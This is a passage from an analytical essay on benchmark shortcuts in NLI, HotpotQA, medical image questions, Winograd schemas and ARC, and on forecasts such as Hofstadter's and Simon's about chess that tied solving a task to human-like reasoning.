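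Other probes used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, and reached 92% and 77%. These results are less impressive than they sound because the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may use an X-ray and still give the same answer it would have given without it. It would then be counted as not relying on the image.

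Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that when a model answers a question without the image, it may either represent an image that isn't there or work from the text alone. They present this as a hypothesis because they found correlations and didn't test what causes the answers.

### Sentence pairs and two-step questions

Researchers had found similar problems in text-only benchmarks years earlier. In natural language inference, a solver reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, might be true or must be false. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote a 2017 claim that a system must handle nearly the full complexity of language understanding to do well at the task.

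For SNLI, a large benchmark, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that had to be true, one that might be true, and one that contradicted the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on these sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common one. The workers had taken predictable shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often used words like "nobody" or "never". To write a sentence that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as running to catch a stick.

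Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those this classifier got right and those it got wrong. A leading model that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The model probably benefited from the same cues, but 72.7% is far above chance, so it must have used something else as well.

Poliak and colleagues tried the same idea on ten datasets and beat the most-common-answer baseline on six. On one of the six, their one-sentence model also beat the best published result for models that read both sentences. They note that some of this success could come from legitimate knowledge of the world. For example, anyone who knows some biology can judge the sentence saying that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes without reading the other one. That relies on knowledge of the subject rather than on a cue like the word "nobody".

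The questions in *HotpotQA* (2018) seem to need two steps, like the one about Dallas. Each was written from two Wikipedia paragraphs, which solvers had to find among eight irrelevant ones. The paper concluded from a reading of 100 sampled questions that most required at least one fact from each of the two paragraphs.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* by building a model that read each paragraph separately and so couldn't combine facts across paragraphs. On F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one, it scored 67.1, close to the best model's 69.8. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve was set up to protect. The intended first step is to identify the animal as the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a solver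 can find the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", there without taking that step.

People could skip the step too. On 200 questions of this linked type, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 without one of the two necessary paragraphs. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions and judged that only 27 required two steps with the paragraphs provided. In another 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out. So the same question could require two steps with one set of paragraphs and one step with another, and nobody could tell from the question alone how many it would take.

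The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on comparison questions, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. This supports the claim that a solver needs both paragraphs, but only if it hasn't already learned the writers' birth dates.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for cues in 19 more recent benchmarks. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from features such as single words, pairs of neighbouring words and readability measures. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so 80% accuracy on a balanced yes/no test counts as 0.6. The classifiers scored above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning.

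It is less clear whether language models use these cues. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifiers got right, but those items might be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive and say that settling the matter would take experiments that alter the cues.

### Students without the passage

People can also answer questions when the input is missing. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students multiple-choice reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those who did well tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard with the passages tended to be hard without them. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading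 section substantially measures something other than reading comprehension.

The organisations behind the SAT ran their own test of a revised version of the exam. According to Education Week (1994), 350 high school students who answered questions without seeing the passages did better than chance but worse than students who saw them. The gap was as large as 21 percentage points on some questions.

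Researchers disagreed about what the results meant for the exam. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, reanalysed the critical studies and examined how some questions about a passage can help people guess the answers to others. Together, the questions may reveal the passage's topic and its author's attitude, and a careful student can rule out options that don't fit, which may take considerable reasoning. Powers (1995), in *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, treats answering without the passage as a verbal reasoning task itself.

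A system that answers a medical question without the scan might have used a quirk in the answer options, or it might have inferred the most likely diagnosis from the patient's symptoms. Either way, the question doesn't require looking at the scan, but only the first explanation would suggest that the system isn't reasoning about medicine.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

The obvious remedy is to remove every question that a system can answer without the missing part. In Asadi and colleagues' version, B-Clean, a tester gives several models all the questions without images, discards each question that at least one model gets right, and scores the models on the rest with the images restored. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730. The ranking of the models changed on two of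 the three benchmarks.

Many of the discarded questions may have been sound. If three models guess at random on a question with five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so the filter would discard about half the questions in even a perfect benchmark. The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that gives the same answer with the image is wrong again. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

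A filter can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains the word "no". In the remaining items, "no" appears mostly in sentences that don't contradict the caption, so a model can learn to treat the word as a sign that there is no contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. Other researchers change the training rather than the benchmark. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that a one-sentence model finds easy. Its list of telltale words for contradictions still includes "nobody", "no" and "never".

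*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds that sentences still reveal their labels when language models write them instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns.

Designers can also make the alternatives harder to rule out. Min and colleagues chose new irrelevant paragraphs that their single-paragraph model was most likely to mistake for relevant ones, and its score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. But when they retrained it on questions with paragraphs chosen the same way, its score rose to 60.1, and it still could not combine two paragraphs. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead joins simpler questions, so that the answer to the first appears in the second, and selects combinations meant to force a solver to connect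 them.

Each of these methods removes only the shortcuts that someone thought to test, using the solvers available at the time. MMMU-Pro, for example, is a revised version of an earlier benchmark, without the questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still got 47.9% of it right without images, when guessing would give 25%. Winograd schemas also had statistical cues, and grid puzzles had unintended rules, even though their designers had tried to prevent shortcuts.

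If models do poorly when part of each question is removed, that doesn't show that a benchmark measures the intended process, because the questions may be too hard even when complete. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced sentence pairs designed to be hard for existing models. In the second of its three rounds, a model trained on the new data scored 42.6% when it saw only one sentence of each pair, far less than such models score on SNLI. But a model that read both sentences scored only 0.7 points higher, at 43.3%, so the intended process could account for very little of its success. That model had learned to use both sentences, since it scored 71.3% on the easier first round, compared with 51.0% for the model that saw only one.

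A shortcut can also be in the part that the tester removes. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position would have dropped to chance without the pictures, just as if it had been using their shapes. Similarly, if one hospital's X-rays carried a printed label and most of its patients had pneumonia, a model could diagnose pneumonia from the label. Removing the X-rays would also remove the label, so the model would appear to depend on the image as the designers intended.

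## The forecast that a task falls only when machines think as people do

People who decide that a benchmark requires a certain process often go on to predict when machines will solve it. For a task T and a process R, their argument usually goes like this:

1. People do T by using R.
2. Any machine that does T will use R too.
3. Machines won't have R soon.

It would follow that machines won't do T soon, and that the first machine to do it will show that machines are capable of R. The two statements about machines are enough to support both conclusions, however people do T. But the way people do a task is usually the main reason for thinking that machines will have to do it the same way.

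It is hard to know how people do a task. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people said that human grandmasters don't examine 200 million sequences of moves a second, as the computer did. The computer scientist Drew McDermott would ask them how they knew. They usually replied that grandmasters aren't aware of considering so many moves, he explained in a New York Times article excerpted in Afflictor's *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think*. But people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. McDermott tended to agree that grandmasters search differently, and objected only to using introspection as evidence. Different people may also do the same task differently, like the students who used either words or mental images to compare sentences with pictures.

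### Chess and general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that there might someday be chess programs that could beat anyone, but that they would have general intelligence and not be exclusively chess programs. One of them, he suggested, might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

This view was reasonable at the time. In the mid-1970s, the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion, had studied how the programs differed from human experts. Experiments showed that strong players quickly recognise the type of position and the kind of strategy it calls for, while programs search through long sequences of possible moves. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best players without a general ability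 to recognise abstract patterns, and Hofstadter was convinced.

Deep Blue chose its chess moves by searching. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) quotes a description of its method: for each legal move, the computer considered its opponent's possible responses, then its own responses to those, and so on. If each position allows 30 moves, there are 729 million sequences of six moves. A computer examining 200 million sequences a second would finish these in under four seconds, but sequences of twelve moves would take it about 84 years. A chess computer therefore also needs a way to judge positions without playing the game to the end and a way to discard unpromising moves early, and Deep Blue had both.

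Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4 to 2, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. It won the May 1997 rematch 3.5 to 2.5, as Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared Hofstadter's speculation with the first match between Kasparov and Deep Blue. Although Kasparov had won, Davis considered the speculation thoroughly disproved, because a program built on very narrow principles could already beat almost anyone. Deep Blue could only produce an extremely good next move. It couldn't talk about poetry, or even about chess. It couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

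Davis also thought that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. The main theme of Hofstadter's book is the ability to step outside a problem and think about it at a higher level. Davis believed that Kasparov had won the match this way, by finding and exploiting Deep Blue's weaknesses. He thought a later program might overcome this advantage at chess, as one did the following year, but held that a reasoner who can abstract will still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but the usefulness of abstraction is no reason to expect that a machine will need it to win at chess.

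After Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue, Hofstadter told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," in an article The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. At a meeting with Google engineers in 2014, he admitted having been "dead wrong" about chess programs, according to Melanie Mitchell, who was there.

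Others used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. McDermott considered Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, since it knew a great deal about a very narrow subject. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* also questions the view, promoted by IBM, that a machine could beat the greatest player in history and still be fundamentally stupid.

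Hofstadter and McDermott agreed about what Deep Blue did but disagreed about whether to call it thinking. If the reasoning supposedly needed for champion-level chess is general intelligence, as it was in the 1979 speculation, Deep Blue shows that a machine can play at that level without it. If that reasoning is any skilful search for good moves, Deep Blue had it, and nobody in 1979 would have had much reason to think such a search was far away.

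### A forecast that was thirty years too early

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the opposite mistake. In a 1957 speech, published in 1958, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their reasons. They believed that research was revealing how people solve problems for which there is no systematic method, that computers could already do the same, and that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to people.

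They admitted that there were still very few examples. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another had found proofs of theorems, and a third played fairly good checkers. They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, but it took decades longer.

Simon and Hofstadter made opposite forecasts, but both expected the winning program to work much as a human player does. Simon had helped to design a program that tried to imitate a grandmaster's thinking by looking at only a few well-chosen moves. He told the reporter in 1996 that he hadn't understood that computers would catch up through brute force rather than selectivity. (He still regarded Deep Blue as a thinker, because it combined the two.) Simon predicted a win far too soon because he thought researchers nearly had a program that worked like a human player, while Hofstadter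 thought they were nowhere near one and predicted that no specialised program would ever win. A mistaken belief about what a task requires can therefore lead to a forecast that is too early or too late.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010, Hector Levesque, who had earlier devised the Summation Room, proposed a test that would be much harder to pass without understanding. It consists of Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences like these:

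- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The solver has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a sentence about town councillors who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councillors.

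Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, set three conditions for a good schema:

- People should find the answer so obvious that they don't even notice the ambiguity.
- Rules about which words go together shouldn't be enough. If some women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, the pronoun can't refer to the pills, so a solver can ignore the rest of the sentence.
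- The schema should be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text gives the answer. For example, a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast is unsuitable, since people often write about fast racecars. They suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

The pairing provides further protection. A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue in the words the two sentences share, such as which object comes first, points to the same answer in both, so it is right only half the time. To do better than chance, a contestant must use the word that changes.

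The designers had considered other ways to solve their test and believed they had blocked them. They called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could reveal who was afraid and who was violent. They expected that a successful system would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and social life, and that the most likely way to provide it was to write it in a formal language the computer could reason with. But they wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

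Even people evidently use sentence structure as well as common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, and sometimes they follow the structure against common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) discusses a reworded version of Winograd's sentence: "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence." Readers generally take "they" in this version to mean the demonstrators, although the facts about councils and protests are the same. The influence of sentence structure made schemas difficult to write, and Davis could produce only about three an hour.

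Several researchers warned that the test might be solved without any progress on common sense. Hofstadter, who had already been wrong about chess, predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve the test.

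### From 58% to 90% in three years

In the first and only competition, held in 2016, six systems attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, mostly from existing texts such as children's books, before a planned round of schemas. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models then improved very quickly. The table shows some results on a standard collection of 273 sentences, where random guessing would score 50%.

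| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural network trained on causes and effects, from the team with the best score in 2016 | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules that search for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a language model, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a similar model, with extra training on WinoGrande, a large set of similar problems | 90.1% |

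People scored 92.1% in one study that used about half of these sentences, and 86.5% in another that used all of them. Vid Kocijan, the lead developer of the May 2019 system, was a graduate student at the time, much as Hovy had predicted.

Kocijan later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with two of the test's designers, Davis and Morgenstern, and others. They concluded that it had been a mistake to think that working out what a pronoun refers to requires commonsense knowledge and the ability to reason with it. More generally, they warned against assuming that computers must accomplish a task the same way people do.

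They also blame the test. Its sentences cover only a small part of common sense and include almost nothing on, for example, ethics or what people know about one another's beliefs. By design, the test did not require explanations, because nobody knew how to grade them, so a system only had to choose between two answers. They also cite research by Elazar and colleagues, who attributed the apparent progress to lenient scoring, cues that remained in the sentences, and knowledge that models had learned from their huge training sets. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these problems, the models' performance fell significantly.

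Some schemas weren't Google-proof. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs but not about repairing trees. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports that 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%) have an association of this kind, and calls Google-proofing the least achievable of the conditions. These sentences explain little of the success, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. A model that scores 90% must have learned something much richer from its training text than which pairs of words often occur together.

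The method the designers favoured did much worse. In 2019, one researcher built a program that reasons with explicit rules. It solved 240 of 285 sentences when a person translated them into a formal language and supplied the relevant background knowledge, but only 120 when software did both jobs. So a rough version of R existed, but nobody had found a good way to supply it with the facts automatically. A forecaster who had followed only this line of research would have expected the test to last much longer.

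How far these results refute the idea that the test required common sense depends on what counts as common sense. RoBERTa may have had some usable information about trophies and suitcases. Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a model with extra training on pronouns might "know" that small objects fit better into large containers but use this only to resolve pronouns. If R means having that information in some form, the test may have required R after all. But the designers wanted to test knowledge that a system could also use to follow a story or pack a suitcase, and Kocijan and colleagues saw little evidence that language models could do this reliably. They were writing about the models available in 2022, so we can infer little from their assessment about the models of 2026.

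### WinoGrande

WinoGrande was designed to repair the test. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems in which the solver fills in a blank instead of interpreting a pronoun, and other workers checked that people could answer them easily. To remove problems with hidden cues, an algorithm trained many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the sentences. It repeatedly removed problems that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, until 12,282 were left. The best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people.

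This gap lasted about a year, until a system called UNICORN reached 91.2%. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of the filtered problems still contained strong associations. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the solver must say which of them had terrible nerves. The filter had also split up many pairs. By their count, 56% of the remaining problems had no twin, so clues in the words that twins share could help again.

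More recent models do well even without extensive training on similar problems. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores of 87.5% for GPT-4 after seeing only a few examples, 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B, and between 69.2% and 80.2% for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. These models all came out by 2024, so the best systems of 2026 can probably do better. *WinoWhat* also provides paraphrases of the problems, which researchers can use to test whether a model depends on the original wording.

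*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes WinoGrande as less challenging for large language models than researchers had expected. It also notes that the original benchmark measures progress only in English, so success on it doesn't show how well models resolve the same kind of ambiguity in other languages. Common sense doesn't depend on speaking English, so this is another reason not to equate having it with solving the benchmark.

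### Adding up the other routes

A forecaster can be right that machines are far from reasoning as people do and still be wrong about when they will solve a task, because there may be several other ways to solve it. Even if each of these is unlikely to work, together they can make an earlier solution much more likely.

Suppose that R has a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and that any machine with R could do T. Suppose also that there are four other routes to T, each with a 10% chance of working by then, and that all five chances are independent. T remains unsolved only if every route fails, which has a probability of

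0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52.

T therefore falls with a probability of about 48%, more than twice the 20% that someone who considers only R would expect.

If T falls, the chance that R has arrived is 0.20/0.475, or about 42%. This is higher than the original 20%, so the fall of T is some evidence for R, but R still probably hasn't arrived.

These figures depend heavily on whether the routes are independent, which they may not be. A sharp drop in the price of computing could help several at once, while a problem with one might lead researchers to put more effort into another. The table keeps each route's chance the same and changes only how the routes relate to one another.

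| How the routes are related | Chance that T falls | Chance that R has arrived if T falls |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 48% | 42% |
| The other four all work or all fail together, independently of R | 28% | 71% |
| No two of the five ever both work by the date | 60% | 33% |
| The other four work only if R arrives | 20% | 100% |

T is more likely to fall when the other routes tend to succeed in different circumstances than when they tend to succeed together, because having four routes that succeed together adds little to having one. A forecaster who expects the fall of T to prove that R has arrived must assume that the other routes can't work unless R arrives, as in the last row, or that they have no chance at all.

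The numbers are made up, and a real forecaster wouldn't know how many routes there are. In 2011, few people would have listed "train a network to predict missing words in a vast amount of text" as a way to solve Winograd schemas. A forecast should therefore include some probability for routes nobody has thought of.

### Why hard tasks may leave few solutions

The contravariance principle of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins is a serious argument on the other side. They developed it to explain why artificial neural networks can resemble brains. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more likely any two successful systems are to be alike in the ways that matter.

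Cao and Yamins compare telling apart two simple shapes on a plain grey background with sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories. Many very different networks could do the first task, and the one that learned to tell stars from moons by their position had found one of the less interesting solutions. There are far fewer ways to recognise a thousand kinds of object from different angles and distances. People can do this too, so a network that succeeds is more likely to work as human vision does.

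They define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the harder task can also solve the easier one. The harder task then can't have more solutions than the easier one, so the principle is partly true by definition, as they acknowledge. But having fewer solutions doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are similar. In 1997, almost no person or machine could play chess at the level of the world champion, but Kasparov and Deep Blue both could, and they chose their moves in very different ways.

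Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for certain neural networks. They compare layered networks of simple units in two ways. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from differences of scale.

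Weak alignment normally allows the individual units to be quite different. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then, under certain conditions, the share of units that match individually at the earlier layer is at least

m/d,

where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the smallest number of them that the task forces any such network to use. A unit counts as used only if it does something that a linear formula couldn't do and the next layer depends on it. If a layer has 100 units and the task forces the network to use 80, at least 80% of the units must match. If an easy task forces it to use only five, the theorem guarantees a match for just 5%.

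A further theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and neither has redundant units, the match almost always extends back through the earlier layers. This is because an early difference would grow at each later step until the two networks could no longer give the same results.

Some experiments also support the principle. Yamins and Nayebi cite studies in which networks that did better at a visual or auditory task matched recordings from the brain better, and others in which the networks' early, middle and late layers matched brain areas in the same order. They also cite a comparison of several dozen language models, which had similar patterns of activity at corresponding depths. The small transformers that learned to add fit the principle too, since every accurate one carried out the same sub-tasks.

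This supports the process forecast less than it might seem to. The theorems compare networks of similar types, with no redundant units, and Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to find out whether brains and trained networks meet that condition. Researchers also need to show that training doesn't tend to produce the rare exceptions. Deep Blue wasn't a network of this type, so the theorems gave no reason to expect it to resemble Kasparov. Cao and Yamins expect systems with different resources and constraints to find different solutions to the same task.

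"Hard" also has a special meaning here, which is how much a task limits the systems that can do it rather than how difficult people find it. The 273 sentences of the Winograd collection rule out few systems, because a solver only has to make 273 choices between two answers. A test with a much wider range of new problems would rule out more, just as the long lists of numbers in the Summation Room rule out a lookup table.

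A more demanding task would make each of the four other routes in the example less likely to work. If each route's chance dropped from 10% to 2%, the chance that T falls would drop from 48% to about 26%, and the chance that R had arrived if T fell would rise from 42% to 76%. The process forecast is therefore more plausible for broad and varied work, such as running a company for a year, than for a list of short questions with a narrow format.

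### Deciding afterwards that a task never required R

After a machine solves a test, people who thought the test required R often say that it never did. This can be an honest correction, as when Deep Blue gave Hofstadter good evidence that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Its designers knew how the program worked, and it plainly couldn't do anything else. The philosopher John Searle went further and called chess mathematically trivial because the players have perfect information and every position has a best move, but both of those things were just as true before any computer could play well.

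Problems arise when people keep the general idea and apply it to another task. In 1979, Hofstadter regarded chess as a creative activity comparable to composing music. In 1996, he said that chess was merely intellectual, whereas music and literature required a soul. Mitchell recounts that Hofstadter later had a pianist play two mazurkas to an audience at a leading music school, one by Chopin and the other by a computer program called EMI. Many of the music faculty misidentified which was which. Hofstadter found this terrifying, partly because it suggested that a bag of tricks might be enough to produce what people value most in the human mind.

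A high score on a task thought to require R could mean either that the machine has R or that the task didn't require it, so choosing between these conclusions takes other evidence about the machine. If someone decides after every success that the task didn't require R, no success can count against their belief that real tests of intelligence require R. Always concluding that the machine has R is just as bad, because it prevents them from discovering that a task didn't require it.

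The Winograd paper shows that a forecast can be hard to pin down even when its authors are careful. Its strongest claim is that anything that answers a series of schemas correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense. The designers preferred to defend a weaker claim, that it is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. The weaker claim is only about behavior, so the systems of 2019 didn't refute it, but it also can't support a forecast that machines will pass the test only when they can reason. The designers also said that they were agnostic about statistical methods, but that a system using statistics alone would not conform to "the spirit of the test". A forecaster needs to decide beforehand whether such a system would count.

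To make a process forecast testable, its author would have to settle several things in advance:

- **The task and the passing score.** "Human level" is too vague. On the 273 Winograd sentences, 90.1% is above one estimate of human accuracy and below another.
- **What help a system may have.** The Winograd designers saw no point in training systems specifically on schemas, but the systems that passed had trained on similar problems, in one case thousands of them.
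- **What R is, and how to tell whether a system has it.** This evidence can't be the score on T, or the claim that only R can solve T would be true by definition.
- **A date and a probability.** Otherwise, a forecaster can always say that the task will hold out a little longer, or that a 20% chance happened to come off.

Once these are settled, some results would count clearly against the argument. If a system without R passes the test, the claim that every machine will need R is false. If a system with R passes, the result is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. If no system has passed by the forecast date, the forecast was right about timing, but the reason for it may still have been wrong. If machines acquire R and still fail, the task must also require something else.

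By this standard, Simon and Newell's chess forecast was worth making, although it was wrong. It specified the task, the level of play and the deadline, so anyone could see in 1967 that it had failed. People can still disagree about how to judge it. In an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

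Hofstadter set no deadline in his speculation, but he did specify what kind of program would win at chess, so Deep Blue could refute him. It did so only because people could read its program and see that it didn't have general intelligence. Nobody writes out the steps that a language model follows, so when one passes a test, such as the later ARC puzzles, it is much harder to tell whether it has the reasoning that the test was thought to require.

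## The ARC puzzles, from 2019 to 2026

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark he meant to be unsolvable by narrow methods like Deep Blue's. It is probably the most deliberate attempt yet to build a test whose solution would reveal how the solver thinks. ARC now has three versions, and by November 2026 the best model scored above 95% on all of them.

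An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be that groups of fewer than three touching cells of one colour turn green. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce its partner, choosing the grid's height and width and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. People see the grids as pictures, but researchers usually give them to language models as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour.

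### Chollet's reasons for the design

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or build it in from the start. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, it is the average over many tasks of

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one with fewer priors and less experience is more intelligent.

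Generalisation difficulty measures how much a system needs beyond the simplest program that fits its training data. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training data, and S the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is

H(S | T) / H(S),

where H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. If T already does well enough on the test, the difficulty is zero.

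Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose the training data label −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. One of the shortest programs that fit these points is "true if the number is above zero". If the correct label for −0.1 is true, this program gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so ARC applies the definition only through its design:

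- Each of the 1,000 puzzles has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help.
- A solver sees too few examples to learn the rule from statistics.
- The only knowledge a solver needs is close to what Chollet considers innate in people, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry. The puzzles contain no language.
- People made most of the puzzles by hand, because a solver might work out the program behind computer-generated ones.
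- Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private, so developers couldn't solve them first and write the solutions into their systems.

He suggested that a program that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally take human-like fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). In support, he noted that people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do on other mental tasks. But people's minds presumably work in broadly similar ways, and the correlation may not hold for a machine that solves the puzzles differently.

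Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Allen Newell's 1973 hope that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. He wrote that they might fail if ARC turned out to have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts". He also wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. He thought a solver might search for short programs in a language built for the purpose.

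### What each version was meant to test

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark. It refers to the original as ARC-AGI-1 and has added two harder versions. The table summarises the foundation's account in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Version | Released | Format | What a solver supposedly has to do | Time people need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | Infer a new rule from a few examples | About 30 seconds |
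| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Grid puzzles | Reason in several steps, apply rules in sequence, interpret symbols | About 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | Explore, model the game, work out the goal, plan | About 8 minutes |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. They tested each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

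The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who had completed it and took the middle one's number of actions, h, as the human baseline. An AI system that needs a actions scores

(h/a)²

on that level, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Five times as many earns 4%, and at that point the test ends the attempt. Later levels count for more. The foundation wanted to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works.

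### From 20% to 100%

The first ARC competition, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The winning program resembled the solver Chollet had sketched, and similar programs scored highest for three more years. In the 2024 competition, the best score was 53.5%, from a neural network that kept training on each puzzle's examples during the test.

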